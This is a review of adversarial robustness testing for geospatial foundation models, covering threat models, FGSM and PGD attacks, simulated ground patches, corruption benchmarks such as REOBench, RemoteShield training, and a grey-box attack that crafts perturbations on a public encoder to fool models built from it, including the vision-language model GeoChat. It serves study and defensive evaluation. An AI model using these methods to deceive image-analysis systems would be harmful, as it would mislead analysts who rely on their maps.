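# Adversarial robustness testing of geospatial foundation models for aerial image analysis

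## Geospatial foundation models and how crafted inputs test them

A geospatial foundation model is a large neural network trained on satellite or aerial images of the Earth. Many users then adapt it to their own tasks, such as mapping land cover, finding vehicles or answering questions about a scene. Some of these models learn from Earth imagery from the start, while developers adapt others from general vision models.

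Adversarial robustness testing measures how such a model behaves when someone deliberately alters its input. The tester takes an image that the model handles correctly and searches for a small change that causes an error, which produces an altered image called an adversarial example. The tester records how often the search succeeds and how large the change had to be. Natural corruptions such as haze, blur or sensor noise also cause errors, but no adversary selects them.

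Researchers first showed adversarial examples on satellite images in 2018, before most geospatial foundation models existed. Much of the evidence therefore comes from single-task classifiers or networks trained on everyday photographs, and it may not hold for the newer models.

### Encoder and head

In *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a foundation model as a large model, pretrained on diverse data, that learns general representations and can be used for many tasks. They note that geospatial data have more spectral bands than ordinary colour photographs, which adds information but also noise and redundancy.

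Prithvi-EO-2.0, from IBM, NASA and academic partners, is a typical geospatial foundation model. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (*Prithvi-EO-2.0*, 2024) trained it on 4.2 million samples from NASA's Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 archive, in which each pixel covers a 30-metre square of ground. Each sample shows the same place on four dates, in six bands (blue, green, red, near infrared and two bands of shortwave infrared). The model is trained by masked reconstruction. The software cuts a crop of 224 x 224 pixels into small patches and hides some of them at random. The encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into lists of numbers (features), processes only the visible patches. A second network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels from those features, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. The method can use so much data because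 it doesn't need labels.

To use the model for a task, users keep the encoder and attach a head, a smaller part that turns features into a label, a map or a box. Szwarcman and colleagues used a single linear layer as the head for scene classification, which assigns one label to the whole image, and a standard decoder called UPerNet for segmentation, which labels every pixel. Pretraining the larger version, with 600 million parameters, took about 58,000 GPU-hours, while every fine-tuning run in their study fitted on one GPU. So few users will train an encoder themselves, and many different flood maps and crop maps will depend on the same one.

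*GeoChat* (Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision-language model that answers questions about overhead images in text and gives the coordinates of objects if the user wants them. A general-purpose image encoder, CLIP, divides a 504 x 504 pixel image into 1,296 patches and produces 1,024 numbers for each. A small adaptor converts these into vectors of 4,096 numbers, the input size of the language model Vicuna-7B, which writes the answer. Kuckreja and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in the language model, on about 306,000 pairs of images and instructions, and left the encoder and the adaptor frozen.

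The only part of GeoChat that processes pixels is a public encoder whose weights the developers did not change, so an attacker can download and study it without obtaining the rest of the system.

### What an attacker could alter

A test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, nobody can say what result would refute a claim that a model is robust. With overhead imagery, an attacker could intervene in at least four places.

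The first is the scene on the ground, where somebody adds or removes material or changes the texture of a surface, and the satellite accurately records the result. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, list what makes this hard. A single satellite image can span more than 11 kilometres, so the attacker can realistically change only a few small areas. Real materials have fixed spectral signatures, so the attacker can't choose the value of each band freely. The satellite also returns every few days, so the same alteration has to work in different light and seasons.

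An attacker could instead access the image file after the sensor records it and before the model reads it, through a download server, storage system or preprocessing step. The attacker can then change any pixel in any band, without the limits of a physical attack.

An attacker can also influence a model by adding altered or mislabelled images to its training data. Prithvi's pretraining archive is vast and comes from public agencies. Fine-tuning sets are easier targets because they are small. The flood-mapping dataset that Szwarcman and colleagues used has 446 images, so a few dozen bad ones would be a sizeable share.

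Finally, an attacker could replace the published weights that users download from public repositories with a version containing a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model err when it appears in an image. Carlini and colleagues place tampered weights, errors in the processing pipeline and planted triggers outside the scope of research on adversarial examples.

A pixel-perturbation test assumes that the attacker has access to the image file. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers often make this assumption without stating it. They concede that small-change threat models match real threats poorly, and that robustness to tiny pixel changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend these threat models because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That seems right if the attacker controls the file, but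 it is a less safe inference for an attacker on the ground, who can make large changes in a small area but cannot tune millions of pixel values individually. A model could fail the pixel test badly and still withstand most of the objects an attacker could lay out in a field.

The pixel test is also useful when there is no attacker. If a thorough search finds no harmful change up to a given size, random disturbances of that size are unlikely to cause harm.

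The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the whole model. In a black-box test, the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals but may see its answers to queries. In a grey-box test, the attacker knows one part of the model, such as GeoChat's public encoder. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption for judging a defence, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. The assumption is also accurate for any model whose weights can be downloaded.

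### The attack as an optimisation

During training, a loss function scores how wrong the model's output is, and the developers adjust the weights to make the loss small. An attack turns this round. It holds the weights still and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a bounded maximisation. For an image x with correct label y, a model with weights θ and a perturbation δ:

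maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single value. For 8-bit images, testers usually write it as a fraction of 255, the number of brightness steps between black and white. With a budget of 2/255, the attacker can change each value by up to two steps.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, solves the problem approximately in one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the error. FGSM uses only the sign of that information and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

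x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α instead. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π stands for the pulling back. Testers commonly start PGD from several random points within the budget, because different starts can end in different places.

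How much the extra steps matter depends on the model and the measure. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares attacks at a budget of 8/255 on a defended system that finds defects in photographs of industrial parts. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the system scored 97.7 on clean images, 78.2 under FGSM and 76.2 under PGD. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, lowered the score to 67.1. Testing with one-step FGSM alone would therefore have overrated the system by 11 points. The encoder is a general vision foundation model and the images are not aerial, so the scores do not transfer, but the same ordering of attacks would be expected elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM alone because it was a demonstration and was never a strong test.

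The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as "crop field" for an image of an airfield, and minimises the loss for that label instead of maximising it for the true one. Targeted attacks are usually harder, but they better represent an attacker who wants to hide something specific, because an analyst may be suspicious of a random error but accept a plausible one. The same methods apply to other outputs if the loss is summed over the pixels of a segmentation map or the words of a vision-language model's answer.

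### A worked example with a linear score

Why should a change of two brightness steps do anything at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each contribution pushes the same way, and the total shift is

ε × (mean absolute weight) × (number of input values)

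A colour image of 224 x 224 pixels has 224 x 224 x 3 = 150,528 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 2/255, an attack can shift the score by about 1.18. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, and starts at 1.0, the correct class has a probability of 73%. The attack lowers the score to -0.18, a probability of 45%, which flips the answer without visibly changing any single pixel.

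An input with six bands instead of three has 301,056 values, and an attacker can shift the score by about 2.36, which lowers the probability in the same example to 20%. If the attacker could also alter all four dates of a Prithvi sample, the shift would reach 9.4.

If every value moves by the same 2/255 but up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift for the three-band image is then only 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller than the aligned shift. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a small handwritten-digit network with random noise gave it almost no protection against FGSM, because such noise rarely lines up with the direction FGSM uses. FGSM examples fooled the network 89.4% of the time after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% of the time after training with noise of the same maximum size, depending on the type of noise.

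For deep networks, this arithmetic is only an intuition. A deep network has a local slope that changes with the image, rather than a fixed weight for each pixel, and FGSM treats that slope as constant over the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues studied digits and small colour photographs and found many separate maxima of the loss around each image. As the budget grew, harmful perturbations aligned less with the initial gradient, and some pointed against it. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) discusses linearity alongside an older explanation, in which adversarial examples occupy rare pockets of the input space, and a later one, in which networks rely on patterns that predict the label but break under slight changes.

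The doubling from three bands to six proves nothing about Prithvi, because it assumes that the average weight stays the same when inputs are added, and a network with more inputs may well give each one less weight. The argument is still a reason to test multispectral models with attacks that can alter every band.

### A budget for photographs and a budget for reflectance

The usual values of ε are based on the precision of 8-bit images. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that these images discard everything below 1/255 of their range, so a good classifier should give the same output for inputs that differ by less than that. Budgets of a few steps out of 255 are a natural extension, since people can hardly see changes that small.

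Neither argument fits the data that Prithvi takes as input. Archives generally store reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back, in finer steps than 8 bits allow. Human eyesight is no guide either, because people can't see shortwave infrared. The effect of a given budget also depends on the surface. On a reflectance scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 2/255 is about 0.008. In the near-infrared, a change of that size is trivial over dense vegetation, which reflects much of the light, but it can be as large as the signal over clear deep water, which reflects almost none. Many pipelines then rescale each band by its own average and spread before passing it to the encoder, so a budget set after this step corresponds to a different physical change in every band.

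Studies of hyperspectral images, which have a hundred or more narrow bands, no longer express perturbation budgets as fractions of 255. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) uses budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. These are numerically about 2.6/255 and 7.7/255, but a reader needs to know how the data were scaled before equating them with budgets for colour photographs. For reflectance data, it would be more informative to report the budget for each band in physical units and compare it with the sensor's noise.

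### What a sound test reports

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack within a stated budget. Papers often also report an attack success rate, but its definition varies, and rates with different definitions are not comparable. If an untargeted success rate counts only images that the model first classified correctly, robust accuracy can be calculated from the other two figures. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% success rate has 45% robust accuracy. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of models that map changes between two dates, instead defines success as the relative drop from the clean score because its models produce maps rather than single labels.

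A few classes dominate land-cover data, so overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the others. In the hyperspectral study, FGSM at a budget of 0.03 reduced one task-specific network's overall accuracy on a scene of Pavia University from 98.7% to 59.6%. The average accuracy over the scene's nine classes, which weights rare and common classes equally, fell to 16.6%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

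A report should also state the budget and the attacker's knowledge, and preferably show accuracy over a range of budgets, which helps check the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues observe that a budget of half the full range of pixel values can turn any picture a uniform grey, so no model can beat guessing at that budget. If a test shows otherwise, the attack is broken. A larger budget should also never lower the attack's success rate, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. When the attacker with full knowledge does worse, the usual cause is a defence that hides the gradient without removing the weakness.

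Every such report should include a random-noise control, in which the tester adds noise within the same budget as the attack and measures accuracy again. If the noise does as much harm as the attack, then either the model is fragile in general or the attack is poor, and the tester can conclude little about adversaries. In the change-detection study, random noise and jitter did limited damage while gradient-based attacks did a great deal, which shows that the direction of the change mattered, not only its size.

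### The first demonstration on satellite images

Czaja and colleagues used a computer to simulate attacks at the ground, the hardest of the four access points. They selected 66 places with at least eight usable views each from the Functional Map of the World, a dataset of satellite images labelled by the function of buildings and land. The model was a DenseNet, a convolutional network fine-tuned only to classify these images. Their white-box attacks overlaid an opaque square patch on the centre of each scene and optimised its colours to make the model classify the scene as one of four targets: crop field, hospital, office building or park. They used image metadata to scale the patch so that it always covered the same area of ground.

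| Side of patch | Views used to design it | Target label reached | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Larger patches worked better, but the number of views used to fit a patch mattered more than its size. A patch fitted to one image often failed on the next pass, when the season or the exact position had changed. At every patch size, fitting to four views at once raised the targeted success rate to more than two and a half times the rate for one view.

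Some of the errors in the last column may be due to plain obstruction, because an opaque square 30 to 50 metres wide can cover the building that the model has to recognise. The targeted successes are harder to explain that way. None of the six experiments used a plain patch of the same size as a control, as random noise was used earlier. The study also used only images with little cloud and a high sun, and involved no physical patches. It shows that such patches can exist for one classifier of that period, but not how a foundation model would respond.

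Later attacks mostly altered the image file instead of the scene on the ground. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) reports that researchers applied FGSM and its iterated variant to a range of scene classifiers and found that examples computed on one model could mislead others, an effect known as transfer. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Xu and Ghamisi with the first universal adversarial examples in the field, made with a black-box method that exploits weaknesses common to many models. *GeoThreat* (2026) traces the spread of attacks from scene labels to segmentation maps and radar images.

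### Fixed benchmarks and open-ended search

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without a reliable clean accuracy for comparison, and published scores for geospatial foundation models sometimes disagree widely even without an attack. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers and counted 401 different benchmarks. More than a third of the papers with usable data reported no results on any of the ten most popular benchmarks. In 252 cases, at least two papers gave a score for what appeared to be the same model, benchmark and protocol. The scores agreed to within 0.1 points in half of these cases, but differed by at least 5 points in 47 and by at least 10 in 18. For example, two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for CROMA, a model for radar and optical images, on mapping cashew plantations.

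Corley and colleagues extracted the results with language models and checked them by hand where two passes disagreed. They do not claim that each gap is an error, since papers often did not report details such as the choice of head. Whether or not the gaps are errors, some are at least as large as the effect of an attack that lowers a model's score by ten points. A tester therefore has to measure clean and robust accuracy in one run, with the same head and images, rather than take the clean figure from another paper. They also found that 39% of the papers released no weights, which rules out an independent white-box test of those models.

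The audit called for a shared evaluation tool that every developer would run. *geo-eval-harness* (2026) is such a tool, and its first results suggest that rankings should be read cautiously, because confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of comparisons among the ten best models. It also found that tests using only colour bands understate the performance of multispectral models. With all its bands, OlmoEarth averaged 78.4 on four datasets, while the best colour-only model averaged 75.8. A robustness test that gives such a model only three bands would test a weakened version of it and omit channels that an attacker could use.

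*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) rated 89 models on seven dimensions, from ease of access to offline use, but did not rate resistance to attack. Nearly a third of the models offered users no support beyond source code. In a pilot survey of 11 scientists at a conservation centre, ten said they validated outputs by spot checks against high-resolution images. When asked what would make them trust a model, they most often chose a clear display of where it was uncertain. Spot checks might well expose a grossly wrong map, but an uncertainty display is a weaker safeguard against an attacker because models are often confident in their errors on adversarial examples. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. The survey is tiny,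 and classifying digits is very different from mapping land cover, but it is worth testing whether uncertainty displays for geospatial models also fail to flag errors caused by an attack.

A benchmark fixes the images, attacks and budgets in advance so that laboratories can compare results. A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, can use any method the owner allows and change its plan after each failure. For example, it might test Prithvi by leaving the pixels unchanged and falsifying the date and coordinates that some versions of the model accept as additional input. It might test GeoChat by varying the question.

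Carlini and colleagues wrote for academic evaluations, but they ask evaluators to think much as a red team does, like an "infinitely thorough" adversary, and they warn that an evaluation can pass every item on their checklist and still be incomplete. They illustrate the advantage of directed search with a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while somebody who looks for it on purpose may find it quickly. However, red-team results are hard to compare across models. The number of failures a red team finds depends on its skill and the time it had, so a short list is weak evidence that a model is safe and no evidence that it is safer than another.

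## REOBench: foundation models under ordinary image damage

Researchers have tested geospatial foundation models against haze, blur and sensor noise far more often than against adversarial attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 152 papers that Corley and colleagues had audited and found only one model, HyperSIGMA, whose developers had reported tests with FGSM and PGD. For most of these models, the only published robustness figures therefore concern natural corruptions. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides many of these figures, covering six tasks and twelve types of corruption.

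### Models, corruptions and the size of the drop

Li and colleagues sorted the models into three families by pretraining. Masked-reconstruction models such as SatMAE, Scale-MAE and RVSA learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, as Prithvi does. Contrastive models (RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP) learn to match images with their captions. Language-based models, such as GeoChat and VHM, connect an image encoder to a language model. The team gave models in the first two families a new head for each task and trained them further on clean images, but tested most of the language-based models without training them on the test datasets.

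REOBench covers scene classification, segmentation, object detection, captioning, question answering and visual grounding, in which the model locates the object that a phrase describes. All the images are high-resolution optical images. Three of the 12 corruptions imitate atmospheric and lighting effects (cloud, haze, and changes in brightness and contrast), and six imitate sensor or transmission faults (two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing stripes and heavy compression). The other three rotate, rescale or shift the image. Li and colleagues left these three out of the language tasks because they can change the correct answer.

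Each corruption has five severity levels. Motion blur, for example, smears the image over 2 pixels at the mildest level and 10 at the most severe, and haze mixes in a white layer at 20% to 60%. The main measure is the clean score minus the average score over the K corruptions:

drop = A(clean) − (1/K) · Σₖ A(corruption k)

The published averages weight every corruption equally, although some are much more common than others in practice. The table shows the smallest and largest drop in each family, in points.

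| Task and measure | Masked reconstruction | Contrastive | Language-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification (accuracy) | 12.2 to 29.4 | 5.1 to 8.3 | 3.9 to 5.0 |
| Segmentation (overlap with true map) | 8.6 to 10.4 | 5.2 to 7.8 | not tested |
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 5.5 to 8.5 | 5.5 to 6.4 | not tested |
| Captioning (score from a language model) | not tested | not tested | 1.0 to 3.9 |
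| Question answering (accuracy) | not tested | not tested | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Visual grounding (accuracy) | not tested | not tested | 2.2 to 5.6 |

RVSA had the largest drop, from 84.6% to 55.3% on scene classification. Li and colleagues suggest that masked reconstruction makes a model depend on fine detail, which corruptions destroy, whereas matching images with text teaches it broader features. This explanation is plausible for scene classification, but the gap between the families is much narrower in segmentation and almost disappears in detection.

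The most harmful corruption also depends on the task. Motion blur lowered scene accuracy by 58 to 62 points for four of the five masked-reconstruction models, and by 17 to 39 points for the contrastive and language-based models. The fifth masked-reconstruction model, SatMAE, lost 8 points to motion blur but 44 to haze. In segmentation, motion blur reduced the eight models' scores by an average of 3 points, while salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced them by about 16.5. In detection, rescaling did the most damage, lowering scores by about 14 points. Shifting the image was the mildest corruption overall.

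A larger encoder did not consistently improve robustness. The larger version of GeoRSCLIP lost less than the smaller one in scene classification (5.6 points against 8.3) but more in segmentation (7.8 against 5.2).

### Small drops can mislead

A model with a small drop can still score lower on damaged images than one with a larger drop. In segmentation, the smaller GeoRSCLIP lost the least but scored only 46.3 on damaged images, while RVSA lost the most and still scored 59.4. LHRS-Bot had the smallest drop in the benchmark, 0.16 points in question answering. Its accuracy was 35.72% on clean images and the same under seven of the nine corruptions. A model that answered from the question alone would produce a result like this, so the small drop is weak evidence of robust vision.

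The choice between points and percentages also matters because it can reverse a conclusion about robustness. In their NeurIPS slides, Li and colleagues divide the drop by the clean score. The conference abstract of *REOBench* puts the range at less than 1% to over 25%, while an earlier version put the upper figure at 20%. Fine-tuning GeoChat for visual grounding raised its clean score from 19.0 to 55.5 and its drop from 2.2 to 3.1 points, which looks like a loss of robustness. But as a share of the clean score, the drop fell from 11.8% to 5.7%.

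A later paper, *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025), reports a detector that averaged 69.0 under the same twelve corruptions, with a drop of 4.4 points. The best average in the original detection results was 64.0.

### Other sensors and real changes of place

The original benchmark did not include Prithvi and had no multispectral images. The conference slides add multispectral models and describe them as still brittle. Lehmann and colleagues, who provide more detail, froze 16 encoders, including Prithvi's second version and several networks trained on everyday photographs, and fitted the same simple head to each. They applied sensor noise and motion blur to nine datasets, some of them multispectral, and synthetic cloud only to the four used for classification.

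On those four, mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under cloud of middle severity and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Sensor noise at the same two levels lowered it to 15% and 8%. Motion blur did the least harm, leaving it at 66% and 47%, although it did the most harm to scene classification in REOBench. The two studies used different models, images and severity scales, so their severity levels are not comparable.

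Encoders pretrained on Earth imagery were no more stable than those trained on everyday photographs, and they were more overconfident. Under moderate cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 for the Earth-imagery encoders and 0.24 for the general ones. On clean images, it was less than 0.04 for both. Calibrating confidence on clean data beforehand did not close the gap. Letting a model decline the 10% of images on which it was least confident also helped little, since under severe damage the remaining answers were hardly more accurate. An uncertainty display would therefore be a poor safeguard here, even without an attacker. Lehmann and colleagues tested only frozen encoders, and fine-tuned ones might behave differently.

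Synthetic cloud is only an imitation, whereas *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested models on real changes in the data and found that no single model dominated. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the study covered unseen regions, sensors and periods, all the models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance, and pretraining on Earth imagery gave no advantage.

### Average case and worst case

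A corruption benchmark alters its images without regard to the model. An attacker looks at the model, or at a surrogate for it, and searches for the input that does the most harm. Written side by side, with "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two scores over n images are:

average case = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/K) · Σₖ correct(f(cₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

worst case = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over s in S of correct(f(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

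Here the cₖ are the fixed corruptions and S is the set of all changes the attacker may make. Suppose that exactly one of twelve corruptions makes the model fail on each test image, and that the harmful corruption varies from image to image. The average score is then 11/12, or 91.7%, and the scores in every column of the results table may be just as high, but an attacker who can choose the corruption for each image succeeds every time.

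The published figures show some of this gap. The larger GeoRSCLIP averaged 91.8% on damaged scenes but 71.0% under motion blur. RVSA averaged 55.3%, and 23.5% under motion blur. If an attacker could choose among the twelve corruptions, accuracy could be no higher than the motion-blur figures, and would probably be lower because the most damaging corruption differs between images. The corruption score is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a lower bound.

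A model's corruption score is not an upper bound on its score under a pixel-perturbation attack, because the two tests cover different sets of changes. An attack budget of 8/255 permits a change of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the mildest haze can brighten a black pixel by 0.2. A model could in principle fail in haze and still withstand a small-budget attack. A model that handles haze but fails under attack is more worrying for anyone who has seen only its corruption score.

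In the worked example with a linear score, an attack with a budget of 2/255 shifted the score by about 1.18. The strongest Gaussian noise in REOBench has a standard deviation of 0.08, ten times that budget, but would typically shift the same score by only about 0.03. The benchmark's haze and blur also don't target a particular model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker may craft artificial fog to fool a specific model.

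This also makes the ranking of the model families less useful to a security tester. The language-based models had the smallest drops in scene classification performance, but GeoChat's image encoder is public, so an attacker can use it directly to compute harmful perturbations. GeoChat's steadiness under random haze is weak evidence of how it would behave under those perturbations.

### RemoteShield and consistent answers

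Min, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RemoteShield*, tried to train a model that answers questions about overhead images to withstand damage to both the question and the image. Users write in haste, leave words out or digress, so the researchers used a second language model to rewrite each question in one of four styles: casual, long-winded, abbreviated, or reflecting the user's role and urgency. They checked the rewrites by hand. They degraded the images with synthetic cloud and fog, reduced contrast and slight blur.

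Training started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general vision-language model, and used about 20,000 examples. The model answered each example several times under four conditions: both inputs clean, only the image damaged, only the question reworded, and both changed. A scoring rule compared every answer with the correct one and selected the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation then raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst for both the fully clean and the fully altered input, so the model learned to give the same good answer to both.

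The results below compare clean inputs with inputs whose image and question were both altered. The model responds five times to each version, and agreement measures how closely its clean and altered answers match. For grounding, agreement is the average overlap between the predicted boxes.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Relative drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.2% | 63.3% | 7.2% | 82.3 |
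| | GeoChat | 65.4% | 39.3% | 40.0% | 47.5 |
| | RemoteShield | 75.1% | 70.7% | 5.9% | 85.1 |
| Question answering | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.4% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 71.3 |
| | GeoChat | 81.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 72.6 |
| | RemoteShield | 89.5% | 86.7% | 3.2% | 91.7 |
| Visual grounding | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.0% | 49.4% | 8.5% | 59.3 |
| | GeoChat | 25.2% | 7.4% | 70.8% | 7.7 |
| | RemoteShield | 68.5% | 64.4% | 6.0% | 65.9 |

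The gain is largest in question answering. Part of RemoteShield's lead comes from higher accuracy on clean inputs, which is unsurprising because it was trained on these tasks. The other models were also not trained on this combination of fog and rewording.

GeoChat lost 26 points on aerial scenes here, whereas in REOBench, on the same collection of scenes, it lost less than 1 point under cloud and about 1.3 under haze. The reworded questions may well account for most of the difference, but the fog was also designed differently, and the main comparison changed the image and the question together. A test that varies only the image could still miss a large weakness in a model of this type.

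Adding damaged examples to ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly. In visual grounding, accuracy on altered inputs was 48.2%, below the model's 49.4% before fine-tuning. The relative drop from clean to altered inputs was 5.6%, slightly smaller than RemoteShield's, but only because clean accuracy had also fallen. Training on the best answers alone reached 58.2% on altered inputs, and adding the contrast with the worst answers raised accuracy to 64.4%.

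Min and colleagues also increased the fog strength from 0.10 to 0.85 on their scale. RemoteShield's grounding accuracy fell from 68.9% to 50.6% and the starting model's from 53.9% to 35.7%, so both lost about 18 points. RemoteShield remained well ahead throughout and lost a smaller share of its accuracy, but its training did not reduce the number of points lost to heavier fog.

These tests include no crafted image attacks. The only type of perturbation RemoteShield had not seen in training was a text change, in which the researchers replaced some English letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. RemoteShield still located 67.2% of the objects. An attacker might use this substitution, but the researchers did not search for the replacements that would hurt the model most. The fog patterns were also random. RemoteShield's performance against a PGD attack on its image input is unknown, and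 its steady performance in fog does not set a lower bound on it.

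## Attacks computed on a public encoder and used on models built from it

In a grey-box attack through a shared encoder, the attacker computes a perturbation on the public encoder alone, then uses it against models that others have built from that encoder. The attacker doesn't need access to those models' heads or training data, and alters only the images, not the published weights.

### Adversarial Neuron Manipulation

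In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, which they called Adversarial Neuron Manipulation, on classifiers of aerial scenes. The public networks were two ResNets and two VGGs, all convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. None of them is a geospatial foundation model, so the results are better evidence about the attack method than about how Prithvi would respond.

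Each feature that an encoder produces is the activation of one neuron, and ResNet50, for example, produces 2,048 of them. During training, a head adjusts to the range of activations that ordinary images produce, and the attack pushes one activation far outside that range. For a neuron φ in the public network f, the objective is:

maximise φ(x + δ; f) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

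The formula contains no label and no head, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's task. Bai and colleagues chose a target value t for the neuron and minimised (t − φ)², averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. This produces one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image, and preparing it requires no aerial images. The best target was ten standard deviations above the neuron's mean. In a trial with one ResNet50 neuron, that target reduced accuracy to 5.3%, while a target equal to the mean left it at 86.5%. A far more extreme target, 5,000, left accuracy at 18.4%.

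A stronger version of the attack drives 12 neurons at once. It starts with one neuron and adds the others one at a time, always choosing the neuron that has the highest mutual information with the group so far. If activations follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between a group Ω and a candidate φ is:

I(Ω; φ) = ½ ln( det Σ(Ω) · σ²(φ) / det Σ(Ω ∪ φ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and σ² is the candidate's variance. For two neurons with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for 0.9. The search therefore collects neurons whose activations vary together. Bai and colleagues reason that such neurons carry much of the information needed for a task. This version of mutual information depends only on covariances, so it measures only linear relations, although they say that mutual information captures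 non-linear ones.

The victim models classified aerial images from two standard datasets, UCM and AID. UCM has 21 classes, such as harbour, runway and golf course, and AID has 30. The researchers retrained only the last layer of the ResNets and the last three layers of the VGGs. Their attacks used a budget of 16/255, eight times that of the earlier worked example, and they averaged the results over ten patterns. The table shows the victims' accuracy when the attacker had the same public network that the victim started from.

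| Images | Victim | Clean | One neuron | 12 random neurons | 12 selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | ResNet18 | 93.2% | 18.3% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| | ResNet50 | 94.5% | 20.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| | VGG11 | 90.8% | 50.2% | 32.3% | 28.3% |
| | VGG19 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| AID | ResNet18 | 89.7% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| | ResNet50 | 90.4% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| | VGG11 | 89.8% | 35.9% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
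| | VGG19 | 87.4% | 24.4% | 11.2% | 8.9% |

On AID, the strongest attack reduced the accuracy of the two ResNets to only slightly above the 3.3% expected from guessing. The number of neurons used mattered much more than how they were chosen. Using 12 random neurons instead of one lowered average accuracy by 10 points on UCM and 8 on AID, while selecting the 12 by mutual information lowered it by only about 2 points more.

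The published results include no random-noise control, which is a real gap at a budget this large. But when the researchers attacked a single ResNet50 neuron, its activation rose sharply while the other neurons changed little. This suggests that the pattern has its intended effect rather than just adding noise.

### Victims built from other networks

Bai and colleagues also tested the patterns on classifiers built from a different network, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, which the attacker never used. They report that accuracy on these unseen models fell by an average of 48 percentage points on UCM and 60 on AID.

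Both published averages are probably too high. The results table has a blank wherever the attacker and the victim use the same network, and the averages match the table only if each blank is counted as a drop to zero accuracy. Across the victims the researchers tested, accuracy fell by an average of about 39 points on UCM and 54 on AID. These drops are still large, given that the attacker knew neither the victim's network nor its task.

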